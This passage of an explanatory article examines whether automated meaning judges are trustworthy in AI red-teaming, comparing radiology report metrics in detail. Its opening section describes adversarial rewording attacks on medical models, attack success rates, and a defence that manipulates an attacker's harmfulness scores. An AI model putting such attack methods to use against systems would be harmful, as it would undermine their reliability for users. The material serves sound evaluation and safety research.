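# Can automated judges of meaning be trusted in AI safety evaluations? Evidence from radiology report metrics

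## What is a meaning judge, and why do red-teaming results depend on it?

A meaning judge, also called a semantic-fidelity judge, is an automated procedure that decides whether one text, the candidate, keeps the meaning of another, the reference. It can be a formula that compares two lists of numbers, a small classifier, or a large language model following written instructions. Researchers who test AI systems for safety use these judges because their experiments produce far more pairs of texts than people could read. They calculate the percentages they report directly from the judges' verdicts.

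Red-teaming results can depend on whether two questions are judged to mean the same thing. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether AI models that read medical images give the same answer when a question is reworded. MedGemma 4B, a Google model, answered yes when asked whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, but no when asked whether there was radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung. The paper lists this pair as a flip because the model gave opposite answers to the same question about the same image.

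That count is right only if the two questions mean the same thing. "Collapsed lung" is the everyday name for a pneumothorax, which is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall. But doctors also use "lung collapse" to mean atelectasis, in which part of the lung itself loses air and shrinks, and another row of the same list pairs those two terms. The benchmark's rule is to keep a rewording only if both questions would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. If "collapsed lung" means atelectasis, this rewording breaks the rule, because an X-ray with a pneumothorax and no atelectasis makes the right answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The model gave those same answers, so it may have been correct both times. Its answers alone can't show whether the two questions mean the same thing. That has to be judged separately, and in this benchmark, which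 has 92,856 rewordings, a language model does the judging.

Researchers count changed answers because average accuracy can hide them when rewording makes some answers wrong and happens to correct others. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four AI systems for reading pathology slides showed no measurable change in accuracy when the questions were reworded, yet 8–23% of their answers changed. Tran (2026) reports a similar result in *perturber*, a software library for altering prompts. Swapping easily confused words into a set of science questions barely changed each model's accuracy, but about fifty answers changed. Interpreting these counts as instability depends on the claim that the questions kept the same meaning.

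### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means probing a system to expose its weaknesses. With a language model, this usually means altering prompts until the model gives a harmful, false or inconsistent answer. Researchers usually summarize the results with the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attempt is counted as making the model fail. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 reported this rate.

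Some attacks do not try to preserve meaning. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions that models had answered correctly and let an attacking program alter them over up to five rounds. The models then answered about 94% of them incorrectly. Some alterations added a distracting story. Others inverted the question or negated an answer option. After a change of the second kind, a good model should change its answer, so the testers have to work out again which answer is right. A meaning judge matters most when testers claim that the alterations did not change the question's substance.

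Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, build that claim into their definition of success. They study systems that answer a question from a passage supplied with it, and they look for rewordings of the question that make the answer depart from the passage. Their formula, in words, is:

*attack success rate = (questions with a faithful answer before the rewording and an unfaithful one after it, where the rewording kept the meaning) ÷ (questions with a faithful answer before the rewording)*

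The condition about meaning is in the numerator, so each rewording that the judge rejects removes a success. Sharma and colleagues tried different settings of one attack, which swaps individual words in the question, on two small models. The attack appeared to work on 80–100% of the questions before the meaning check and on 0–20% after it. The fractions imply only 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the differences between settings mean little, but the overall drop is too large to put down to chance. According to the check, most of the apparent failures were answers to a different question. A reader who saw only the unchecked results would have concluded that these models almost always fail when someone rewords a question.

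### Checking the input and checking the output

Sharma and colleagues' meaning condition checks that an altered prompt still asks the same thing as the original. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SECA* with the question of what p is in 24 = 2p. Asking which number gives 24 when doubled is a fair rewording, and a model that answers anything but 12 has made a mistake. Changing the equation to 24 = 3p barely alters the sentence but changes the right answer to 8. Liang and colleagues call this a meaning-shift attack and do not accept it as evidence of a hallucination. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that unless someone verifies the rewordings of clinical questions, researchers cannot tell an unstable model from one that responds properly to altered facts.

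An output check compares the model's output with a reference, which may be a correct answer, a source document or the model's own answer before the attack. In *MedDialBench* (2026), language models play the doctor in conversations with simulated patients, some of whom behave in misleading ways. A separate language model then decides whether the final diagnosis means the same as the true one. *When Background Matters* (2026), which studies attacks on medical image models, instead uses a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1. The judge gives at least 0.9 when the attack altered a critical diagnostic detail in a plausible way, and 0.2–0.3 when the wording changed but the core clinical meaning survived. Scores of 0.4–0.6 are for changes that "could be interpreted as a simple rephrasing".

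A mistaken verdict has opposite effects in the two jobs:

| Job | Judge wrongly finds the same meaning | Judge wrongly finds a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Creates a failure: the model responded properly to a changed question, and the new answer counts against it | Hides a failure: the testers discard a fair rewording that did mislead the model |
| Output check | Hides a failure: a wrong answer passes as right | Creates a failure: a right answer in other words counts as wrong |

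One of the successful attacks that Sharma and colleagues print looks like a failure created by the judge. The original question asked for the total number of shares of a company's common stock on a certain date, and the model gave the figure. The altered version asked for the "total number per share". The model replied that it could not answer from the passages, which is reasonable because the altered question makes no sense. When checking outputs, a judge that treated "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different conditions would mark a correct diagnosis wrong, and one that treated type 1 and type 2 diabetes as the same would miss an error. A judge that too readily treats texts as equivalent therefore makes models look less robust than they are when it checks inputs, and more accurate than they are when it checks outputs.

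### Three kinds of judge

The kind of judge that needs the least computation measures embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The judge treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pairs that score above a chosen cut-off count as having the same meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a filter of this type with a cut-off of 0.90, which they chose after manually inspecting 100 pairs. Above that cut-off, two annotators found the questions equivalent, with 94% agreement, and below 0.85 the meaning often drifted. The method is fast enough to search thousands of candidates, but similar texts can differ in a single word that changes the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues warn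 that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score, and the two equations with p have the same problem. The rewordings that Sharma and colleagues' final judge rejected had already passed a cosine cut-off, at settings from 0.75 to 0.99.

Entailment judges test whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier called a natural language inference model takes the pair and gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. It has to do this in both directions, because "severe chest pain" entails "chest pain" but not the reverse, and a one-way test would let a rewording drop the severity. Alkaeed and colleagues ran three such models on 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions. They kept a rewording if, for at least two of the models, the probability of entailment reached 0.85 in both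 directions and that of contradiction stayed below a limit. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the 1,776 rewordings that passed, after which 1,761 remained. The stages are not fully independent, because Alkaeed and colleagues set the 0.85 threshold by seeing where the language models' approvals levelled off.

The third kind is a large language model with a prompt that defines "the same" meaning. Sharma and colleagues tell theirs to imagine it is an expert in the field of the question. Their criteria include "Each query entails the other" and "The New Question would result in the same correct answer". They also specify that a question about percentage shares is not equivalent to one about ratios. The model returns true or false with a brief reason. Written criteria can cover things that cosine similarity cannot, but they leave room for discretion. Under strict two-way entailment,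 the new question cannot add information, yet another criterion allows additions that are "important to the question and non-contradictory". Alkaeed and colleagues use a stricter prompt, telling the judge to reject any change in diagnosis, medication, symptoms, records or clinical context, including a change to the side of the body or the addition or removal of a "not". Liang and colleagues set five conditions and also show their judge the correct answer to the original question, to make the comparison easier.

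A language model might approve rewordings because they barely differ from the original. To guard against this, Tran measures how many characters changed alongside the judge's verdict, and gives the judge some edits that do change the content. The judge found the same meaning in 15% of the content-changing edits on average, against 67% of ordinary alterations, so it does respond to meaning. The 67% is harder to interpret, because some of the ordinary alterations, such as adding an emotional preamble, arguably change the message.

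### Meaning is not harmfulness

Many red-teaming studies also use a harmfulness judge, which decides whether a model's answer is harmful or complies with a harmful request. It looks at the answer, sometimes together with the request, and needs no reference text. Its mistakes have different causes from those of a meaning judge. Wan and colleagues gave eight harmfulness judges the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under one attack. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. It was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other according to a human annotator's labels. The judges' results differed partly because they used different definitions of harm. For example, when asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusal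 phrases counts that answer as a successful attack, though a person may well see no harm in it.

A meaning judge and a harmfulness judge can give opposite signals about the same pair of texts, and *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this. Some attackers score each of the target model's answers with a harmfulness judge and use the score to improve their next prompt. The defence rewrites the answers before the attacker sees them, changing the harmfulness score but keeping the meaning. A meaning judge checks for entailment in both directions and rejects rewrites that drift from the original. The attacker's scores then indicate progress where there is none. If texts with the same meaning can receive different harmfulness scores, a good record at judging harmfulness is no evidence of competence at judging meaning, or the reverse.

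### Terms for measuring a judge

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the measurement, and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. Sadanandan and Behzadan had a second language model, from a different company, recheck 500 of their pairs, and it agreed with the first on 458, or 91.6%. This is evidence of reliability, but two models that both equate "collapsed lung" with pneumothorax would agree whether or not the terms mean the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen their validation. *MedDialBench* relies on similar evidence. Its judge and a second model agreed on 220 cases with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), while the comparison with human labels covered 28 dialogues. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid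 measurement*, argue that validity is a general problem in red-teaming, and that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

Three further terms describe a judge's mistakes. Suppose 100 test cases contain 20 real failures, and a judge flags 16 of them and 8 of the 80 non-failures. Its true positive rate, the share of real failures it flags, is 16/20, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-failures it flags, is 8/80, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 16/24, or about 67%.

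A meaning judge can have high precision and still miss many cases. If a positive verdict means "same meaning", the entailment filter that Alkaeed and colleagues used had a precision of about 99%, because their clinician accepted 1,761 of the 1,776 rewordings that passed. No human reviewed the 224 that failed, so nobody knows how many good rewordings the filter rejected.

When a judge gives a score instead of a verdict, researchers often use Kendall's tau to compare rankings. Suppose a radiologist orders four AI-written reports from best to worst as A, B, C, D, and an automated metric orders them A, C, B, D. Four reports make six pairs, and the radiologist and the metric agree on the order of every pair except B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical orders give 1, reversed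 orders give −1, and a value near 0 means the metric's order is little help in predicting the radiologist's. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties, which occur, for instance, when several reports each have one error. Calculating an attack success rate also requires a cutoff score that separates acceptable reports from dangerous ones. Tau measures only order, so even if a metric ranks reports well, tau doesn't show where that cutoff should be.

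### Why radiology is a useful test

When an AI system writes a report on an X-ray, a radiologist has often already written one on the same image, which can serve as the reference. Other radiologists can compare the two and count the errors. Small differences in wording can also change the patient's treatment. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one short word, but the first may lead to a chest tube. A metric that misses the "no" therefore doesn't measure whether the report would guide treatment correctly.

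Red-teaming often lacks both the reference text and the qualified experts. An input check can use the original prompt as a reference, but an open-ended answer to a hostile prompt usually has no agreed correct version. No profession trains its members to decide whether two prompts ask the same thing. To check their judge, Liang and colleagues relied on two annotators with at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering and access to Google and Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues were also limited by what their annotators knew when labelling harmful answers. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

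## How do radiology metrics compare the meaning of two reports?

A radiology report metric is an automated judge of meaning. It usually scores how far an AI-written report agrees with a radiologist's, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The earliest metrics compared words. Later ones compared disease labels, then medical terms and the relations between them. Since 2024, most new metrics have used a large language model to compare whole findings, which are single observations such as "no pneumothorax".

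A short example shows what each method can detect:

- Reference: "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion."
- Candidate A: "Small effusion on the left without pneumothorax."
- Candidate B: "No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion."

A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Candidate A is correct but worded differently. Candidate B copies the reference's wording but puts the fluid on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to insert a drainage needle into the wrong side of the chest. A metric should therefore score A above B. The scores for this example were calculated by hand to illustrate the methods, and the real tools may split or label the text differently.

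### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest comparison counts shared words. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. The F1 score combines them:

*F1 = 2 × shared items ÷ (items in the candidate + items in the reference)*

Candidate A has seven words and the reference has six. They share four words ("small", "effusion", "left" and "pneumothorax"), so A's F1 is 8/13. Candidate B has six words and shares five with the reference, so its F1 is 10/12. The wrong report, B, therefore scores higher.

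BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, also looks at sequences of words. It calculates the share of the candidate's single words, pairs, triples and so on that occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of these shares, and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, was meant for summaries. Its most common version in radiology, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both make the problem worse in this example, because A changes the word order and B does not:

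| Measure (punctuation ignored) | A, correct | B, wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word F1 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| BLEU with single words and pairs | 0 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L, as an F1 score | 0.31 | 0.83 |

A scores zero on BLEU because none of its word pairs occurs in the reference. Word overlap can also miss negation. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "there is a focal lesion" and "there is no focal lesion", which share four of their five words.

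BERTScore, from 2019, replaced exact matches with embeddings, using one for each word in its context instead of one for the whole text. It pairs each candidate word with the most similar reference word and averages the cosine similarities to get precision, then does the same for each reference word to get recall. This raises candidate A's score, because "without" can pair with "no". It also raises candidate B's, because "left" and "right" occur in almost the same contexts, so language models tend to give them similar embeddings. The size of the effect depends on the model. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library of many of these metrics, reports that earlier studies computed BERTScore with different models, numbers of layers and rescaling. Two published BERTScores may therefore not be comparable.

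### Disease labels, entities and a learned composite

CheXbert, from 2020, compares diagnoses instead of wording. It is a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that assigns a report labels from a fixed list of 14 categories, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding". The metric runs the classifier on both reports and calculates an F1 score from the labels. In the example, all three texts have pleural effusion present and pneumothorax absent, so both candidates get a perfect score. The metric no longer penalizes A for its rewording, but it can't detect B's error because the list has no label for the side of the body. It also can't detect a change from "small" to "large" or any disease outside the list. A successor, SRR-BERT, extends the list to 55 labels.

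The score also depends on the rules for doubtful labels. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) counts uncertain labels as not positive, so "possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" count the same. In 12 of the study's pairs, neither report had any positive label. The F1 formula would divide zero by zero for these pairs, so the study gave each an F1 of 1. A related metric, CheXbert vector similarity, skips the labels and takes the cosine between the classifier's embeddings of the two reports.

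RadGraph-F1 compares more of the text. A trained model turns each report into a graph of entities, which are words for anatomy or observations, and the relations between them. It marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, so "no" and "without" become part of the entity they negate. The reference has five entities: an absent pneumothorax, "small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion". Candidate A has four of them and nothing else, for an F1 of 8/9, or 0.89. Candidate B also has four, plus "right", for an F1 of 8/10, or 0.80, so the correct report finally scores higher, but only slightly.

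Adding the relations reverses the order of the two candidates. In the reference, "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and the effusion is located at "pleural". Candidate A omits "pleural" and locates the effusion at "left", so only one of its two relations matches and its F1 for relations is 0.40. Candidate B keeps two of the three reference relations, so its F1 is 0.67. Xu and colleagues explain that the first version of RadGraph-F1 averaged the scores for entities and relations, which here gives 0.64 for A and 0.73 for B. Later versions use other matching rules, so readers can't tell what a paper measured if it reports "RadGraph-F1" without naming the version.

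*RadAgents* (2025) notes another limit, which is that RadGraph requires entities to match literally. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" don't match, though they mean the same thing. RaTEScore (2024) compares the entities' embeddings instead, so synonyms can match. It may also match "left" with "right", for the same reason that BERTScore may.

RadCliQ, from 2023, is a linear model that combines four of these scores: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph-F1. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Its developers fitted the weights to six radiologists' error counts on part of ReXVal, a set of 200 report pairs. A lower score is better. Fitting can give more weight to the more useful scores, but it can't add information that none of them contains. In the example, BLEU is better for B, the disease labels are the same, and the RadGraph result depends on the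 version. The combined score also doesn't show what went wrong, and it isn't a count of errors. It can be negative, as when Huang and colleagues scored reports that a language model had corrected to match the reference and got values around −1.2.

These metrics now serve mainly as a baseline for newer ones. Researchers still compute them, partly because older papers report only these. For example, the November 2026 study of conformal prediction includes BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert labels, RadGraph-F1 and two versions of RadCliQ among its 14 metric variants.

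### Counting errors with a language model

In 2024 several groups turned to language models that read both reports. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, wanted one small enough to run inside a hospital, so that private reports would not have to leave it. They first had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the errors, then trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to produce the same kind of analysis. To cover many kinds of error, they made the pairs in five ways:

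- matching reports at random
- removing and shuffling sentences
- having a model write a report from the image
- choosing the most similar other report by BERTScore
- changing the presence, size, severity or location of findings

GREEN's model lists the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types, which cover false and missing findings, wrong location or severity, and invented or omitted comparisons with an earlier scan. It also labels each error as clinically significant or not. A program then extracts the counts and calculates:

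*GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)*

The GREEN score is 0 if nothing matches. Candidate A has two matched findings and no errors, so it scores 1. Candidate B probably scores 1/2, with one match (no pneumothorax) and one location error. But the model could also count the left effusion as missing and the right one as false, which gives 1/3. If it counted the effusion as a match and its side as an error, the score would be 2/3. GREEN detects the wrong side in all three cases, but the size of the penalty depends on how the language model counts the error.

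The formula has other weaknesses. All significant errors lower the score equally, so a missed pneumothorax counts the same as a misplaced effusion. A report with nine matched findings and one serious error still scores 0.9, while a report with no matches scores 0 whether it has one error or ten. *ReEvalMed* (2025) adds that the six error types do not adequately capture differences in size or expressions of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues later released a smaller GREEN model, trained on another 50,000 pairs that include CT, MRI and ultrasound reports, but it kept the same design.

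### Checking each statement in both directions

RadFact checks whether two reports entail each other's findings, rather than looking for errors from a fixed list. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea from methods such as FActScore, which check in one direction only, comparing the statements in a text with a single trusted source such as Wikipedia. A language model first splits each report into sentences with one finding each. It then decides whether the full reference report entails each candidate sentence. The share that passes is called logical precision, and it falls when the candidate invents something. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the full candidate report entails, and it falls when the candidate leaves something out.

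RadFact compares a sentence with a whole report, so it can handle findings that the two reports divide differently. For example, "bilateral pleural effusions" entails "left pleural effusion", but inferring "bilateral pleural effusions" requires two sentences, one for each side. The model has to quote its evidence before it gives a verdict, and Bannur and colleagues found that this order improved its performance.

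In the example, both of A's statements follow from the reference. The reverse direction takes a little medical knowledge, because A has "effusion" where the reference has "pleural effusion", but a capable model should infer that the effusion is pleural. A's precision and recall are then both 1. For B, "no pneumothorax" follows in both directions and the effusion statement follows in neither, so precision and recall are both 1/2.

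The entailment verdict is only yes or no, so a sentence that the reference doesn't support gets the same penalty as one that the reference directly contradicts. In one of Bannur and colleagues' examples, the candidate mentions degenerative changes in the spine and the reference doesn't. The sentence fails, even though the changes may be real and harmless. A small detail can also make a sentence fail. "Persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "left basilar consolidation", but the reverse fails because "persistent" adds a claim about the past.

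RadFact's score also depends on separate entailment verdicts, six to seven per report on average. Llama 3 70B, the model Bannur and colleagues chose, got 92.0% of these verdicts right in their test, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4. If its mistakes were independent, all the verdicts for a report would be right only about 56–61% of the time. Many mistakes would shift the score only slightly and some would cancel out, so they affect averages over thousands of reports less than the score of a single report.

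The splitting step can also lose content. After Bannur and colleagues split a set of reports into single-finding sentences, CheXbert recovered 96% of the original labels for an enlarged heart but only 3.4% of those for pneumonia. If the splitting removes a diagnosis from both reports, RadFact can't count an error about it.

### Correcting the candidate line by line

In FineRadScore, Huang and colleagues prompt a language model, either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, to make the fewest changes that would make the candidate's content match the reference. Each change deletes, replaces or inserts a line. The model explains each change and rates the severity of the error it corrects, from 1 (no action needed) to 4 (an emergency). A report with no corrections scores 0. Any other report's score is either the sum of the ratings or the highest one.

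Candidate A should need no correction. Candidate B needs one line replaced. If the model rates the wrong side as a non-urgent error that calls for action, the score is 2. If it instead deletes the line and inserts a new one, giving both edits that rating, the sum is 4 but the highest rating is still 2. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 often replaced a line where a radiologist had deleted one and inserted another, so the sum partly measures editing style.

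The prompt tells the model to ignore differences of style, but the model doesn't always do so. When candidates only paraphrased the reference, GPT-4 made an average of 0.75 corrections per report, and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5. Most were in the lowest category, but each still adds at least 1 to the sum. At 3.5 corrections, a correct report in unfamiliar wording would score worse than candidate B, which has one real error. Using the highest rating instead of the sum reduces this problem, but then a report with five urgent errors scores the same as a report with one.

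### Weighting errors by their consequences

GREEN, RadFact and FineRadScore have no explicit medical rules for deciding how serious an error is, and their scores are hard to check. Since 2025, new metrics have addressed these weaknesses. CRIMSON, by Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), addresses the first by giving GPT-5.2 guidelines written with chest radiologists, along with the patient's age and the reason for the scan where available. The model extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it calls for action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it calls for no action, and 0 if expected or benign. For example, calcium in the aorta gets a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

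A finding that appears in both reports earns credit, which falls if details such as its side, size or certainty are wrong. Each significant mistake about a detail adds 0.5 to a penalty, and negligible ones add nothing. With *w* for the weight of the finding and *p* for its total penalty:

*credit = w × w ÷ (w + p)*

*S = (total credit − total weight of false findings) ÷ total weight of the reference's findings*

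A missing finding earns no credit but still counts in the denominator. If *S* is zero or more, it is the final score. If *S* is negative, the CRIMSON score is −*D* ÷ (1 + *D*), where *D* is the amount by which the false findings outweigh the credit. This keeps the score above −1. When the reference has no findings with any weight, a candidate without false findings gets 1. Otherwise, a score of 0 means the candidate is no more useful than a standard report that says everything is normal.

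Suppose the small effusion in the example has a weight of 0.5. Candidate A earns the full 0.5 and scores 1. Under the guidelines, the wrong side counts as a significant error, so candidate B's credit is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.25, and its score is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. If the language model didn't match the two effusions and treated them as one missing and one false finding, B would score −0.33. The score therefore still depends on the language model's judgement, even though the formula is exact.

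The fixed penalty has an odd effect in short reports. If the only finding were urgent, with a weight of 1, reporting it on the wrong side would give a score of 0.67, higher than the 0.5 for the effusion, because the penalty of 0.5 is smaller relative to the weight of an urgent finding. In a report with several findings, the weighting works as intended, because the same mistake removes more credit from an urgent finding (0.33) than from one with a weight of 0.5 (0.25).

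Baharoon and colleagues also built three test cases about location errors. CRIMSON and GREEN ranked the reports as radiologists did in all three, while seven older metrics, including RadGraph-F1, BERTScore and RadCliQ, got all three wrong. Three cases is a small sample, and CRIMSON's developers wrote them, but the hand calculations suggest the same weakness in the older metrics.

CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down. A candidate report therefore can't gain points with routine phrases such as "the bones are intact". It could also leave out "no pneumothorax" without penalty, even if the doctor had ordered the X-ray to look for one.

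### Asking both reports the same questions

ICARE compares answers to questions about the reports. In *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation*, Dua, Kwon and colleagues (2025) run two copies of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. One is given only the reference report and the other only the candidate. Each copy writes four-option multiple-choice questions about its report, and then both answer all the questions using the report they were given. The score is the share of questions they answer the same way.

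Llama answered 66–77% of the questions correctly without seeing any report, so Dua and colleagues keep a question only if the model gets it right with the report and wrong without it. This leaves about 9 to 13 questions per report. They calculate agreement separately for questions written from the reference and from the candidate. A candidate that omits something should score badly on the reference's questions, and one that invents something should score badly on its own. They call agreement on the reference's questions a proxy for precision and agreement on the candidate's questions a proxy for recall. RadFact uses the two terms the other way round.

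In the example, a question about the side of the effusion would get the answer "left" from the reference and candidate A, but "right" from candidate B. If that were the only question, A would score 1 and B would score 0. If a question about pneumothorax also passed the filter, B would score 1/2. If no question covered the side, B would get a perfect score. The filter may well remove the pneumothorax question, because most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax and a model can guess the answer without a report. The filter is meant to remove questions a model can answer from general knowledge, but it probably also removes many questions about normal findings, including some that matter.

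ICARE's score varies from run to run because the questions change. Dua and colleagues reran it with different random seeds and found that averages over the whole dataset were stable, with a standard deviation below 1%. For single reports, the standard deviation was up to 15 percentage points in most cases and above 20 in fewer than 6%. ICARE is therefore better suited to comparing two systems than to deciding whether one report is safe.

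*ReportQA* (2026) generates its questions from predefined templates instead. A language model answers them using only the candidate report, and the score is the share it gets right. Templates make it easier to ask about the same details every time, but the metric doesn't test details that have no template.

### Matching findings one by one

To make scores easier to check, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) designed RadMatch so that every penalty can be traced to a pair of findings or to an unmatched finding. They object that GREEN doesn't tie its error descriptions to particular sentences, and that CRIMSON extracts, matches and grades findings in a single step that nobody can inspect. RadMatch separates this work into three stages.

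**Extraction.** A language model reads each report separately and breaks it into findings. For each finding, it records whether it is normal or abnormal, the side of the body, any change since an earlier scan, any measurements and a short statement of the remaining details. It also rates each finding's importance as critical, urgent, notable or routine. The importance of a normal finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. For example, "No pulmonary embolism" (no blood clot in the lung) is critical if the scan was meant to look for one.

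**Matching.** The model then groups findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports disagree about it. For example, "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a match with one error, instead of counting as an omission and an invention. A finding on the left also matches the same finding on the right. A match can include several findings, so "bilateral pleural effusions" in one report can pair with a left and a right effusion in the other. A program checks that every finding is either in a match or on the list of unmatched ones, and repeats the step up to twice if the model has dropped or added any. The program doesn't test whether the matched findings belong together.

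**Grading.** RadMatch compares matched findings on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurement. Fixed rules decide status and side, the language model judges the six attributes that depend on free text, and the two share the work on change over time and measurements. For example, a rule flags two sizes that differ by more than 20% and at least 2 mm, and the model then decides whether the difference matters. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care, and minor if the candidate is partly right. Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of five verdicts:

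| Verdict | When it applies | Does it count as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The findings match without any difference | No |
| Partial | The findings match with only minor differences | No |
| Incorrect | The findings match, but their status is opposite, a difference is major, or the candidate hedges on a critical finding | Yes |
| Missing | A reference finding has no match | Yes, unless it is a routine normal statement |
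| Spurious | A candidate finding has no match | Only if it describes an abnormality |

The main score is the number of significant errors, called sER. With *r* for the reference, *c* for the candidate and *σ(e)* for the importance of an error *e*, the formula is:

*sER(r, c) = Σ 1[σ(e) ∈ {critical, urgent, notable}]*

The bracketed condition equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so summing it over all errors makes sER the number of errors that are not routine. When an error involves findings from both reports, RadMatch assigns it the higher of their levels. If the reference has an urgent edema and the candidate has a routine "no edema", the error is therefore urgent. RadMatch also splits the total into errors on the reference's side, such as omissions, and errors on the candidate's side, such as invented findings. A second count, aER, also includes routine errors.

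Corbière and colleagues illustrate this with a scan that a doctor ordered to rule out an embolism. The candidate report omits "no pulmonary embolism", states that there is no edema though the reference reports one, and adds a pneumonia that the reference doesn't mention. These are three significant errors, two on the reference's side and one on the candidate's. The candidate also describes worsening wear of the spine as stable, but this error is routine, so it counts only in aER. The reference describes moderate effusions on both sides, and the candidate describes the right one as small, which doesn't count as a significant error.

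In the left/right example, candidate A has two correct matches and an sER of 0. For candidate B, RadMatch would match the two effusions and treat left versus right as a major difference, as its rules require. The verdict would be "incorrect" and sER would be 1. A radiologist who doubts the result can check the record, which shows "small left pleural effusion" beside "small right pleural effusion" and gives the side as the reason. This result assumes that the language model rates the effusion as notable. If it rated the effusion as routine in both reports, the rules would make the difference minor and the verdict "partial". Neither count would then include the error, though it would still be in the record.

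That rating is also the least certain part. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed nearly all the matches but lowered the significance of 25 of the 100 errors it had rated significant. The three stages don't make the score more accurate either, since using a single prompt to have the same language model count significant errors gave results that agreed with radiologists about as well overall. The advantage of the stages is that someone can find and correct a particular mistake.

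RadMatch's error count depends on the language model it uses, which weakens its apparent advantage over a 0-to-1 score as a safety limit. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with several models on the same 624 candidate reports. Among the models that agreed with radiologists about equally well, the average number of significant errors per report (sER) ranged from 2.16 to 2.63. A limit of, say, two would therefore be stricter with some models than with others. RadMatch also counts each wrong finding once, however many of its details are wrong, so an effusion with both the wrong side and the wrong size is one error.

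Like the other metrics, RadMatch compares the texts without using the image. If the candidate includes an abnormality that the reference doesn't, RadMatch counts it as an invention, even if it is real and the radiologist overlooked it or chose not to mention it. The human evaluation in the study of conformal prediction avoided this problem because two radiologists checked both the AI-written reports and the original ones against the X-rays.

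## Which changes of meaning count as errors?

Two differently worded texts almost always differ in some detail, so a judge can decide whether they mean the same thing only after someone has specified which differences matter. Which differences matter depends on what the reader will use the text for. Suppose a reference report places a growth in "segment 7" of the liver, and the candidate report places it in the right lobe. Segment 7 is one of four segments in that lobe, so the candidate is correct but less precise. The missing detail doesn't affect a researcher's count of patients with liver growths, but a surgeon who plans to remove a single segment needs to know which one.

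Published rules disagree about whether leaving out a growth's segment is an error. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, trained judges of radiology reports on synthetic errors, and their guidelines for creating those errors list this omission as harmless. Under RadMatch's rules, the omission is a major error if the growth needs further tests or surgery.

### The six ReXVal categories

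Many later metrics, including GREEN, took their error types from ReXVal, the dataset behind RadCliQ. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, defined six categories. Suppose the reference is "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion, larger than before." A candidate could then make these errors:

- **False finding:** it adds a pneumonia.
- **Omission:** it leaves out the effusion.
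- **Wrong location:** it puts the effusion on the right.
- **Wrong severity:** it calls the effusion large.
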